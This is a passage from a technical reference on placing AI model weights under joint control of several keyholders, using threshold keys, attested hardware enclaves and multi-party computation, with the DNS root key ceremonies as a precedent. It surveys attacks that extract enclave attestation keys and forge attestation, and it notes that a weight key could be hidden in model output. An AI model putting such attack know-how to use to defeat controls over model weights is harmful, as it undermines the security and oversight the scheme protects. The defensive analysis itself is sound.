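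The key is stored in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that do the signing themselves and can destroy the key if someone interferes with them (APNIC, *Signing the root in public*, 2025). Two sites, in Virginia and California, each have seven "crypto officers", and staff can activate a module only if three of that site's officers insert their cards. Seven other people each hold a share of the key that protects the backups, and any five of them can reconstruct it. None of the 21 may be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that runs the root's day-to-day signing key.

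Only the backup key is secret-shared in the sense used here. Each module contains the complete signing key, so the 3-of-7 rule is only as strong as the device that enforces it. Written policy sets the PIN on the officers' cards to 11223344, so the protection comes from keeping the cards inside the guarded site, in safe-deposit boxes whose keys the officers carry. Officers therefore have to travel to the site to take part in a ceremony, and there are normally four ceremonies a year.

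In February 2020 a faulty safe lock delayed a Root Key Signing Key ceremony. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) reports that staff found the fault the day before they needed the safe. A locksmith had to drill it open, and a participant writes in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) that the job took two days instead of "a few hours". There had been no attack, and the safe had worked as designed.

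The pandemic came two months later, and the officers couldn't fly. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020), four of them sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN and PTI staff, who stood in for them. A module requires only three, so for that ceremony the staff could use the key alone, which the rule is meant to prevent. The Register (2020) reported that they signed for nine months ahead instead of the usual three, which delayed the need for another ceremony. The decision was reasonable, but it shows how a threshold can lapse without anyone breaking it. Keyholders of a model should write their emergency rule in advance, and it shouldn't let the operator collect shares.

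The root's managers use the main key a few times a year to approve the working keys used for daily signing. PTI must be able to hold an extra ceremony at 30 days' notice. Keyholders who approve a single release of a model could work at this pace and keep their shares in safes. To approve a new session every day, they would have to keep the shares on computers that can respond within minutes, where thieves can reach them more easily.

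### Lost shares and rehearsals

In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void its election because a trustee had lost his part of the decryption key. According to Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, three trustees each held a part, and the system needed all three. The association reran the vote with a 2-of-3 rule. According to heise's *WTF*, the cryptographers had evidently worried more about two trustees colluding than about locking themselves out.

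Backups guard against such losses, and the root's policy requires almost as much care with them as with the originals. Named couriers carry them in sealed, numbered bags, and if anyone loses track of a bag before the key enters service, the key is considered compromised and is never used. These rules matter because a thief can copy a share and leave the original in place, and without seals or logs the holder wouldn't notice.

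The policy also requires each recovery holder to prove once a year that they still have their share. Keyholders of a model can go further by testing decryption without unlocking the model. They encrypt a random number under the joint public key, and six of the nine decrypt it together. Two such tests with different groups can cover all nine shares, and would reveal an unreadable card or a forgotten password while seven or eight other shares still work. Comparing checksums of the stored ciphertext will show whether the file has been corrupted.

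If too many of the root's recovery shares are lost, PTI can issue new ones from the working modules, which still contain the keys. A jointly generated key lacks this fallback.

### Refreshing shares and replacing keyholders

The people entrusted with a key leave over time, and the hardware protecting it ages. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, only four of the 21 positions are still held by the person who took them in 2010. Wessels and Arends (2026) write in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that the operators retired a root key made in 2023 before ever using it, because the modules protecting it had reached the end of manufacturer support.

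Refreshing the shares protects against a thief who steals them gradually. Shamir's method needed a dealer to choose a new line through the same starting point, but the holders can do this themselves. Each picks a random line through zero, say 3x, 8x and 12x, and sends out its values as before. The three lines add up to 6x modulo 17. Party 1 adds 6 to its share, party 2 adds 12 and party 3 adds 18, so the shares 11, 15 and 2 become 0, 10 and 3. The secret is still 7 and the public key is still 72, so the encrypted file doesn't have to change. Each party also publishes 8 raised to the power of its line's starting value. The result must be 1, so the others can check that no one has made a change that would lock everybody out.

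Refreshing the shares makes theft of the key much less likely over a long period. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance each year of stealing any given share, independently. Over ten years without a refresh, the chance of collecting six of the nine shares is about 10%. With a refresh every year, the thief must get six within the same year, and the ten-year chance falls to about 1 in 87,000. The lower figure depends on the holders destroying their old shares, and nobody can check that they did.

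Replacing a keyholder works similarly. Six current holders each split their share with a new random curve and send one piece to every member of the new group. Each new member combines the pieces it receives, using the same multipliers as in ordinary recovery, and gets a share of the same secret on a new curve. The group can change the threshold at the same time. The departing member's old share won't combine with the new ones.

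Six former or current holders who kept their original shares can still combine them to recover the same private key and decrypt anything encrypted under the matching public key, no matter when it was encrypted. The group should therefore generate a new joint key for later models whenever it distrusts the people who have left. A new key doesn't protect the old model, because a decryption key can't be revoked the way a signing key can. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, reports that the managers of the DNS root switched to a new signing key on 11 October 2026 and plan to revoke the old one on 11 January 2027. After that, computers that check signatures will stop accepting the old key. The group can re-encrypt the model, but anyone with an old copy of the file and six old shares can still read it.

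### Copies made before the lock

Developers encrypt the weights after training ends, but by then the weights have existed in plaintext for weeks or months. Anyone with an unencrypted copy can run the model without the keyholders. Training software saves a copy, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals so that a crash doesn't waste the whole run. Saving one every six hours for 90 days produces 360 of them, and even if the developer keeps only a few, any from the last week is probably almost as good as the finished model. Backup systems copy the checkpoints, and product teams fine-tune copies for particular jobs. Engineers also make compressed versions that store each weight in fewer bits. At four bits per weight instead of sixteen, a two-terabyte model shrinks to 500 gigabytes, which a ten-gigabit link can transfer in about seven minutes.

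The keyholders need evidence that each known copy is gone and that the list of copies is complete. Both are fairly achievable for the DNS root key. The key was generated inside a hardware security module, and the policy lets it leave only in encrypted form, for backup and distribution. Its managers therefore know how many copies exist and where they are. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, a log of every ceremony since 2010, records the deletion of a key and the destruction of two modules at one site in May 2019, and the same at the other site that August.

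It is also possible, though laborious, to give evidence that known copies of a model were destroyed. Witnesses can watch drives go into a shredder and match their serial numbers against purchase records. If a drive will stay in use, an inspector can fill it with random data and read all of it back, which shows that there was no room left for anything else. This is easiest if the developer encrypted its storage from the first day and kept the keys in hardware modules. Destroying a few modules in front of witnesses then makes everything on thousands of drives unreadable, including forgotten files, as long as no copy of the keys exists elsewhere.

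No one can prove that the list of copies is complete, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged and a drive in someone's desk drawer doesn't appear in an inventory. Network records help a little because, as RAND argues, a transfer of terabytes stands out. But the developer usually keeps those records, and they're much less useful to outsiders unless the outsiders had their own tamper-resistant logging in place before training began. A forgotten or hidden copy is discovered only if someone publishes it or uses it conspicuously. A watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights or the output, could then identify the model, but as Zhu and colleagues note, it can't prevent anyone from using it.

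It would be better for the keyholders to generate the joint key before training starts, so that the cluster can encrypt every long-term checkpoint under it. The cluster can't wait for six governments each time it restarts after a crash, so recent checkpoints would need a separate working key that stays inside the cluster's hardware and is destroyed with it, or at least erased, when training ends. The training chips would still hold the weights in plaintext while computing, unless they encrypt them as proposals for "model locking" envisage. But the keyholders would only have to establish that one cluster ran the software it was supposed to run, and an inspector or the hardware itself can provide evidence of that. If the model has already been trained, it is too late to do this, and the keyholders have to rely partly on the developer's word.

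## Running the model inside enclaves that get the key only with joint approval

To use the model, six of the nine keyholders have to let a machine decrypt the weights, and the machine's operator must not be able to copy them. Using an enclave is the least compute-intensive way to attempt this. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory, so the operator sees only ciphertext.

Intel's SGX protects a single application in this way. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Large language models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA's "confidential computing" mode extends this protection to some of its server GPUs.

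### One start of a server

When the operator switches the machine on and the enclave boots, each layer of software computes a hash of the next before handing over control, from the firmware up to the program that runs the model. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one bit of the file changes. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the processor also creates a fresh memory key that lasts only until the enclave stops, and the enclave generates its own key pair.

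Each keyholder now sends the enclave a random number, and the processor replies with a signed report. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write it as

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(\mathrm{Hash}(\text{code}),\ \text{nonce})$$

Here the nonce is the keyholder's random number, and sk is a signing key that the hardware protects. The nonce stops the operator from replaying an earlier report. The report should also contain the enclave's new public key. Otherwise the operator could forward a genuine enclave's report while receiving the keyholders' messages on an ordinary machine.

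The GPUs also sign attestation reports. According to Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a GPU releases the keys for its protected session only after this attestation succeeds.

Each keyholder checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, looks for its own nonce, and compares the hashes with those of the version it approved. The keyholder also needs to know which program each hash belongs to. If the build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical file and therefore the same hash. Any one of the nine governments can then expose a swapped program by honestly compiling the source code and publishing the mismatch, even if the others check poorly. The keyholders can't check the processor's microcode and security firmware this way because they are closed source. They have to trust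 the maker for those, although they can reject any version older than one they choose.

If everything matches, six keyholders carry out the threshold decryption described in the previous section, and each encrypts its partial result with the enclave's public key before sending it. The enclave combines the six results to recover the weight key, decrypts the weights in its own memory and sends them to the GPUs over an encrypted link.

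### What the approved program has to enforce

The keyholders learn from an attestation which program is running, but they have to judge for themselves whether it is safe. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that runs a remote-login server, which would let an administrator log in and change the code after the keyholders had checked the attestation. The approved program therefore needs to have no remote login, keyboard or screen access, and to send out only the model's answers and its logs.

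The model's answers can also leak secrets. Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so each token can carry at most about 17 bits. At a billion tokens a day, leaking two terabytes of weights would take more than two and a half years, and a cap on output would make it take longer. But the weight key is only 256 bits and fits into 16 tokens. A programmer who hid it in one odd-looking answer could decrypt the stored file outside the enclave. It would be safer for a small, separate program to decrypt the weights and erase the key before the inference software starts. Six governments can carefully read a few hundred lines of code, but they probably can't do the same for a full inference stack.

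Limits on use should depend on things the enclave can count itself. The operator controls the network and may also control the clock, so it could extend a one-day session by setting the clock back. A token budget avoids this problem. For example, the program could erase the weights and stop after a billion tokens unless six keyholders have signed a renewal.

The operator can also delete logs on its own disks. The program should therefore send each keyholder signed, numbered records, so that keyholders can tell if any are missing. It should stop running if the keyholders stop acknowledging the records. They needn't include users' prompts, because token counts, account names and settings changes would show whether someone at the operator was using the model heavily at night.

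Requiring a fresh approval after every restart takes almost no extra work. When the enclave stops, its memory key disappears, and the next start produces a new key pair, so the operator can't reuse the old approvals. The program only has to avoid saving the weight key anywhere it could read it again. But servers crash, and if a service has 100 servers that each restart once a month, there are about three starts a day, which together need about 20 approvals. A designer will be tempted to let a running enclave check a new one and pass it the key. An approval then never expires while at least one server is running, unless the token budget applies to the whole group of servers.

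Every software update changes the hash and needs a new approval, including an urgent fix for a security hole. The keyholders should agree beforehand who reviews such fixes and how quickly.

### Joint approval in practice

OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has taken part in two pilots in which an enclave ran code only after two organisations had approved it. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the earlier one, run in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in for its own models, and the Institute supplied five rows of a biology dataset. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock versions of both. The two organisations reviewed and signed the code, and could check the enclave's attestation themselves. An NVIDIA H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud ran the code, and the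 enclave then shut down. The two organisations shared a log of every action.

With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds to move the files and compute. People spent nearly all the rest agreeing on what to run. That is tolerable for an occasional evaluation but would be a heavy burden for six governments approving a session every day.

The 2026 pilot used Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and secret test prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks. AVERI, an institute for evaluating AI, handled the prompts and judged the outputs. Google wanted to keep its weights private, and the evaluators wanted to keep their prompts out of future training data. The party that launches the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power.

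The pilot amounts to a 2-of-2 rule for one computation. It doesn't give anyone joint control of Gemini, because Google can still run the weights elsewhere without asking. Trask and colleagues also report gaps in the checks. The evaluators couldn't inspect all of Google's proprietary code. Outsiders can't reproduce individual builds of the enclave's operating system, because the builds take private signing keys as inputs. Google's own services sign and verify the attestation report. AVERI knew about the proprietary code and accepted the setup, which seems reasonable when the worst outcome is a leaked set of test prompts. Keyholders guarding weights against an operator shouldn't accept it, because one company would run the machine, write code the keyholders can't read and decide whether the attestation is valid.

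Cloud providers sell a simpler component, a key service that releases a key only to a machine whose attestation meets a written policy. Microsoft calls this secure key release, and the key broker in CryptoTensors works in much the same way. Keyholders can require joint approval by each keeping their share in their own account under their own policy, so that the enclave has to satisfy six of the nine policies. If a single account holds the key and asks six people to click "approve", the provider has the whole key and the threshold depends on the provider's software. The same is true if all nine keyholders use the same cloud.

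### Measured overhead

In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured the performance overhead of enclaves on Intel processors and on a single H100 GPU, using Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, tested newer models on up to eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. They ran each test on the same machine with the protection on and with it off.

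| Hardware | Model and load | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| One Intel processor, SGX | Llama 2, 1,024 tokens in and 128 out, batch of 1 or 6 | 4.8–6.2% |
| One Intel processor, TDX | Same | 5.5–10.7% |
| Two Intel processors, TDX | Llama 2 | 12–24% |
| One H100 | Llama 2 7B, various batch and input sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
| One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 simultaneous requests | 34–39% |
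| One B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B, 1,024 in and 256 out, 1 to 32 requests | Under 1% |
| Four B200s, patched | MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 in and 2,048 out, 32 requests | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, patched | Same | 2.8–3.6% |
| Eight B200s, patched | Same, but only 256 tokens out | 14% |

MiniMax-M2.7 has 229 billion weights, stored here at four bits each, and uses about 6 billion of them for each token. It is much smaller than the largest commercial models but large enough to be a realistic test. The eight-GPU figures in the low single digits are for long answers. The eight-GPU figure for short answers comes from a single run, and Asad and Grunseid estimate the noise in such runs at about two percentage points either way.

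The encrypted channel between the processor and the GPU adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction the processor sends, while the arithmetic adds almost no overhead. In one test, the inference software vLLM sent a B200 GPU about 185 instructions per step for a batch of eight requests. This added about 2.3 milliseconds to a 4.5-millisecond step, and output fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Bundling the instructions removes much of this delay. The delay is also a smaller share of each step at larger batch sizes, because those steps take longer.

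The 34–39% loss has a related cause. Normally the GPU starts its next step while the processor is still collecting the last token. With protection on, the standard software made the GPU wait. A patch that moves the copying to a separate worker fixed this. The operator should test its software before asking six governments to approve it.

With several GPUs, the traffic between them also needs encryption, which reduces its speed in collective operations by about 10%. The overall slowdown depends on how the operator divides the model. If the GPUs share the work of every attention step (the part of a layer that compares tokens with one another), they must exchange results constantly. In a separate test of this arrangement, with MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs, the slowdown grew from 9% with 4,000 input tokens to 14.5% with 32,000. With Qwen3.5-397B on eight GPUs, divided so that each attention step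 stayed on one GPU, the slowdown shrank from 11% to 2% over the same range.

Protected loading is much slower than unprotected loading. In one test, data moved from the processor to a GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second instead of 51.6. At that rate, filling a B200's 183 gigabytes of memory takes 52 seconds instead of less than four. GPUs can load in parallel, so this delay matters less than the nearly one hour CryptoTensors would need to load a two-terabyte file.

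Asad and Grunseid also measured training on eight GPUs, which was 10–13% slower. A developer would see roughly the same slowdown from having the chips protect the weights during training, as in proposals for model locking.

The H100 figure looks better than it should because the H100 protects less. According to Chrapek and colleagues, it doesn't encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs. The newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, does encrypt those links, so its multi-GPU results are more useful for judging a joint-control scheme.

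These measurements cover at most one machine with eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid didn't time start-up or attestation, or test whether the protection holds. A model too large for one machine also needs encrypted traffic between machines. Chrapek and colleagues cite 3 gigabytes per second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 without protection. Trask and colleagues name confidential clusters of many machines as their next milestone, so a rack-scale figure for a frontier model would currently be an extrapolation.

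### Keeping only part of the model in the enclave

Older and cheaper GPUs have no protected mode, and running the whole model on a CPU is slow. In *SpliTEE*, Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) found that a GPU was 10 to 27 times faster than a TDX enclave for answers of up to 800 tokens. Several designs therefore keep the sensitive computation in the enclave and send the rest to an ordinary GPU.

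In *SecureInfer*, Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025) use an SGX enclave for the parts of the model they consider most useful to a thief, including the matrices of the attention step and the feed-forward step that follows it. Their prototype, which splits the work between the enclave and a GPU, produced 8.44 tokens per second. That was about half the speed of the GPU alone (17.40) and 4.7 times the speed of the enclave alone (1.81).

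That is weak evidence about a large model, because the test used a cut-down Llama 2 with four layers, running one request at a time with 300 input tokens on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. The GPU took 57 milliseconds per token, which is slow for so small a model on that card, so the slowdown would probably be larger against well-tuned GPU software. Nayan and colleagues also place the nonlinear functions in the enclave in their summary but list some of them on the GPU in their table of components. In their security test, an attacker trains a copy of the model from its answers, which doesn't show whether the split hides the weights from the machine's owner.

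SpliTEE uses simple algebra to mask the inputs it sends to the GPU. Suppose the input is (2, 1) and the matrix is the one from the beginning of this reference, with rows (3, −1) and (1, −3). The enclave adds a random mask, say (5, 4), to the input and sends the GPU (7, 5). The GPU multiplies this by the matrix and returns (16, −8). The enclave has already computed the matrix times the mask, which is (11, −7), and subtracts it to get the correct answer, (5, −1). The GPU never sees the real input, but SpliTEE draws its masks from a bell curve, so they don't hide the input perfectly, and rounding errors limit how large they can be. With two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, this was nearly twice as fast as running everything in the TDX enclave.

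SpliTEE protects users' prompts from a provider that already knows the weights. It gives the GPU the weight matrix, so it can't provide joint control of those weights. Masking the matrix instead works much less well. If the GPU receives W + R, where R is a random mask, the enclave has to subtract R times the input. It can't compute that product in advance, because the input depends on what the user types, and computing it on the spot takes as much work as the original multiplication. Simpler masks weaken the secrecy. Batan Arachchige and colleagues describe an earlier system, SOTER, that multiplies the weights by a random number, but this leaves the ratios between the weights visible. For now, keyholders who want to use enclaves for a large model need GPUs with their own protection.

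### The chip maker and the host

Everything so far depends on the signature on the attestation report. The chip maker puts a unique secret into each chip and publishes certificates for the public key derived from it. Whoever controls the certification keys can certify a chip that doesn't exist. Duddu and He explicitly assume that all parties in their system trust the manufacturer and any attestation signed with its key.

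A maker could in this way forge the report that the keyholders check and have them send their partial results to an ordinary computer. It would have to wait for an approved start, and it would need someone, usually the operator, to route the messages to the false machine. That is why Trask and colleagues say that the cloud provider and the hardware maker would have to collude. In a server with an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs, both makers are a risk, because a false GPU would also receive the weights. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, which adds to the leverage a US government would have in MacAskill's project.

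Stealing a signing key from a chip achieves the same thing without the maker's help, and researchers have now done this several times.

| Attack | Hardware | What the researchers obtained | What it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV | Ability to read and change protected memory | Physical access and under $50 of equipment |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX | Contents of protected memory, including attestation keys | Physical access and about $1,000 |
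| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including fully updated machines | Secret keys, in some cases attestation keys | Physical access and under $1,000 |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | The root secret behind the chip's attestation key | Software only |

The prices for Battering RAM and WireTap come from The Hacker News (2025). A later article in The Hacker News (2025) reports that an attacker could use keys stolen with TEE.fail to run AI workloads that falsely appeared to have NVIDIA's protection. This is the most serious result for this scheme, because a fake server could pass the processor and GPU checks that the six keyholders rely on.

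Intel replied that the two earlier attacks both assume an adversary with direct physical access to the hardware, which SGX isn't meant to stop. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement about the later attack, takes the same position and lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations. Both companies had always excluded such attacks from the threats they protect against. But the operator of a jointly controlled model has physical access every day, and $1,000 of equipment is trivial next to the cost of training a frontier model.

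Some proposals try to make up for this by establishing where a machine is. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that a real fix requires new memory-encryption hardware. In the meantime, it proposes that an organisation endorse particular machines, arguing that a guarded data centre is harder to attack. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) also addresses how to gain assurance that a protected virtual machine runs in a data centre.

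Such an endorsement would be very useful against outsiders. Without it, someone could extract a key from a server in their own garage and use it to imitate an enclave anywhere. If the keyholders accept only chips on a list, an attacker has to reach one of those machines. But the endorsement doesn't help if the operator is the suspect, because the data centre's guards work for the operator. The keyholders would then need their own inspectors, seals and cameras around the racks, and much of the protection would come from physical security rather than from the enclave.

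*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that obtained the root secret of AMD's Milan processors without physical access. AMD chips tie their signing key to their firmware version, which lets a keyholder reject outdated machines. An attacker with the root secret could presumably sign as any version, so an outdated machine would pass as an updated one. Keyholders can leave Milan off their list of accepted chips, but they should assume that another chip on the list will fail some day, and they should be able to remove it quickly.

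### Which adversaries an enclave stops

An enclave works best against a thief who breaks in over the network. Even with the disks, the backups and an administrator's password, the thief would have only ciphertext. An employee of the operator who can't enter the server room is in nearly the same position. In both cases, the protection depends on the approved software having no exploitable bugs. A large inference stack probably has some, so keeping the program small matters as much for security as the hardware does.

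Enclaves protect less well against an employee who can open the server, because since 2025 the equipment needed for an attack has cost less than a laptop. An enclave without outside inspection shouldn't count as protection against the operator, although the operator would still have to mount a deliberate attack instead of copying a file. That gives some protection against a company with a reputation to lose, but much less against a host state, which can send in engineers, order the staff to help and pressure the chip maker.

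Only the limits in the approved program restrict a user who tries to copy the model from its answers. An enclave also doesn't protect against six colluding keyholders, because they can decrypt the stored file on any computer.

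## Running the model on secret-shared weights

An enclave still decrypts the weights inside a chip, and an operator with about $1,000 of equipment may be able to extract them. With secure multi-party computation (MPC), the parties run the model on shares of the weights, so someone who takes one server apart finds only random-looking numbers. As with a shared key, the keyholders have to trust the developer to delete its plaintext copy after splitting the weights.

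### One multiplication

Additive shares make it easy to add hidden numbers, and with three parties, 2-of-3 replicated sharing makes it easy to multiply them too. Each number is still the sum of three random shares, but each party holds two of them, so any two parties have all three between them. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023), built at the Chinese payments company Ant Group, runs language models on this scheme.

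In arithmetic modulo 32, a weight of 5 can be split into the shares 12, 30 and 27, which add up to 69, or 5 modulo 32. An input of 3 can be split into the shares 8, 20 and 7, which add up to 35, or 3 modulo 32.

| Party | Shares of the weight | Shares of the input | What it computes alone | Modulo 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 30 | 8, 20 | 12×8 + 30×8 + 12×20 = 576 | 0 |
| 2 | 30, 27 | 20, 7 | 30×20 + 27×20 + 30×7 = 1,350 | 6 |
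| 3 | 27, 12 | 7, 8 | 27×7 + 12×7 + 27×8 = 489 | 9 |

The three results add up to 15, which is 5×3. Multiplying out (12 + 30 + 27) × (8 + 20 + 7) gives nine products, and the table assigns each to exactly one party that can compute it.

Each party now has only one share of the answer and needs two before the next multiplication. So party 2 sends its result to party 1, party 3 to party 2, and party 1 to party 3. But sending the results as they are would leak information. Suppose someone at party 1 typed the input and knows that it is 3. When party 2 sends its result, 6, the weight share 27 is the only part of party 2's sum that party 1 doesn't know. Only four values of that share would give 6, so party 1 can work out that the weight is 5, 13, 21 or 29.

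To prevent this, the parties first add random numbers that sum to zero modulo 32, say 5, 11 and 16. They can generate these from random seeds exchanged at the start. Their results become 5, 17 and 25, which still add up to 15 (47 modulo 32). After this re-sharing, party 1 holds 5 and 17, party 2 holds 17 and 25, and party 3 holds 25 and 5. The product is now in the same form as the original weight and input, so the parties can continue through all the model's layers.

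In a matrix multiplication, each party adds up its products for a row before re-sharing, so it sends one number per row instead of one per product. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has almost 17 million weights, but each party sends only 4,096 numbers per token, or about 33 kilobytes.

### Rounding, comparing and softmax

MPC works with whole numbers, so the parties store fractions as whole numbers with a fixed number of binary places. With two places, each number is multiplied by 4, so 1.5 becomes 6 and 2.25 becomes 9. Their product, 54, has four binary places. Dropping two of them, which is called truncation, gives 13, which stands for 3.25 instead of the exact 3.375. PUMA uses 64-bit numbers with 18 binary places, so three multiplications in a row without truncation would need 72 binary places, more than the 64 bits available.

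The parties can't simply round their own shares. Modulo 32, the shares 5, 17 and 25 stand for 15, and half of 15, rounded down, is 7. Halving each share and rounding down gives 2, 8 and 12, which add up to 22. The error arises because the original shares add up to 47, and halving them also halves the 32 that should have been subtracted. With three random shares, such errors are common however large the modulus is. With two shares and a very large modulus, they can be made rare, and several systems round locally to save time. Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues (2024) note in *Sigma* that researchers have since shown this shortcut to be insecure, and they use a slower protocol instead.

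Comparisons are harder. On a clock of 32, the numbers 16 to 31 usually stand for negative numbers, so computing an activation function that replaces negatives with zero requires knowing which half of the clock a hidden number is in. No party can tell this from its own shares, because it depends on the sum of all three shares. One method converts the number into shares of its individual bits and does long addition on those, with a hidden multiplication for each carry.

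In *Federated Inference*, Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026) list how many message rounds each operation needs in CrypTen, an open-source MPC library. Addition needs none, and a matrix product needs a fixed number whatever the size of the matrix. A comparison needs more rounds as the number of bits grows. Softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive fractions that add up to 1, needs a polynomial approximation that takes many rounds. The researchers rate softmax the most serious bottleneck.

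PUMA's treatment of GeLU, a common activation function, shows why such functions take so much computation. GeLU is close to zero below −4 and close to the input itself above 3. PUMA fits two polynomials to the range between, with an error of at most 0.014. For each input, the parties make three comparisons whose results stay hidden and compute the input's second, third, fourth and sixth powers. They must evaluate every piece of the function and multiply each by a hidden one or zero, because knowing which piece applied would reveal roughly how large the input was. LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, uses a similar function called SiLU 11,008 times per token in each of its 32 layers.

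For softmax, the parties find the largest score and subtract it from every score. They approximate $e^x$ by $(1 + x/32)^{32}$, which takes five squarings, and set the result to zero when $x$ is below −14. They divide only once, to get the reciprocal of the sum, and then multiply each exponential by it.

Replacing these functions with simpler ones can make them up to ten times more efficient to compute, according to Dong and colleagues, but the model loses quality and needs retraining. They rejected this approach because they wanted to run existing models unchanged. A developer preparing a model for joint control might accept it, because the developer still has the plaintext weights and training data and can retrain the model before splitting it.

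### A seven-billion-weight model on three servers

Dong and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B on three Alibaba Cloud servers, each with 128 processor threads and a terabyte of memory, with a round trip of 0.1 milliseconds between them. With an eight-token prompt, producing the first output token took 200 seconds and 1.8 gigabytes of traffic, and producing two took 365 seconds and 3.9 gigabytes. The paper's title and summary say "five minutes", which is longer than the time measured for one token. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security assurance for hosted models, credits their system, PUMA, as the first to evaluate a model of this size.

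In PUMA, the weights are secret from all three parties, as joint control requires. Each party stores two 64-bit shares of every weight, so its part of LLaMA-7B takes 112 gigabytes, eight times the size of the plaintext model at two bytes per weight. On one test prompt, the output matched the plaintext model's for more than 20 tokens. At over 160 seconds per token, an answer of that length would take more than 50 minutes.

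The network could have carried 1.8 gigabytes in about a second, so computation presumably took most of the 200 seconds. It ran entirely on CPUs, so GPUs could have made it much faster.

### Two servers and a dealer

Later systems moved the work to GPUs and did much of it before the query arrived. They use two computing servers and a dealer that gives them one-time random material in advance.

For multiplication, this material consists of triples. The dealer picks two random numbers, say 9 and 14, and multiplies them to get 126, or 30 modulo 32. It gives each server a share of all three. To multiply the hidden weight 5 by the hidden input 3, the servers reveal only the differences 5 − 9 = 28 and 3 − 14 = 21. These look random to them because they don't know the 9 or the 14. The product is then

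$$30 + 28 \times 14 + 21 \times 9 + 28 \times 21 = 1{,}199 \equiv 15 \pmod{32}$$

Each server can compute its share of this sum alone, because 28 and 21 are now public and the rest only involves multiplying and adding shares. *SecureRouter* (2026) multiplies this way, keeping both the user's data and the weights in shares.

Function secret sharing does something similar for comparisons. The dealer splits a function into two halves, so that each server can apply its half to a public number and get a share of the result. Neither half reveals the function. For a small example, take a clock with eight positions, where 4 to 7 stand for negative numbers, and a hidden number 5. The dealer has chosen a random mask, 6, and given each server a share of it. The servers add the mask and reveal the total, 11, or 3 on this clock. The dealer knows in advance that the hidden number is negative exactly when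 the public total is 2, 3, 4 or 5. So it writes down the answer for each possible total and splits that row into two random-looking ones:

| Public total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First server's row | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second server's row | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Do they differ? (1 means negative) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

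Each server looks up position 3, and one finds 1 while the other finds 0. The bits differ, so the hidden number is negative, but neither bit alone reveals this. The servers exchange no messages after revealing the total.

The numbers used in practice have too many bits for the dealer to write out full rows, so it sends short keys from which each server can compute any entry. For example, the full row for a function that is 1 at one particular 50-bit number and 0 everywhere else would take up about 140 terabytes, but its key is only about 725 bytes by the formula Gupta and colleagues give. Each key can be used only once, because if two hidden numbers used the same mask, subtracting their public totals would reveal the difference between them.

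Gupta and colleagues built Sigma on this method. With GPUs, it ran Llama2-7B in 23 seconds and Llama2-13B in 38. Sigma hides the weights from the client, but the provider, who is one of the two parties, has them in plaintext. That suits a company selling access to its model. For joint control, both servers would have to start with shares of the weights, and the provider would have to give up its plaintext copy.

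In *FuseFSS*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) replaced Sigma's separate hand-written protocol for each nonlinear function with one general method. They gave each party an RTX PRO 6000 GPU and ran GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, on 128 tokens. The online phase, which starts when the query arrives, took 5.1 seconds and used 3.9 gigabytes of traffic. Before that, the dealer took 4.4 seconds to make 65.7 gigabytes of keys. On the same machine, Sigma took 6.3 seconds and needed 81.8 gigabytes of keys.

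Truncation took about one of those 5.1 seconds, more than softmax, GeLU and layer normalisation (which rescales the numbers between layers) combined. Matrix products account for much of the rest. Under Sigma, truncation took about as long (1.1 seconds), but softmax, GeLU and layer normalisation together took 1.9 seconds, which FuseFSS cut to 0.8.

Their appendix includes larger models:

| Model | Tokens | Online time | One-time keys | Time to make the keys |
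|---|---|---|---|---|
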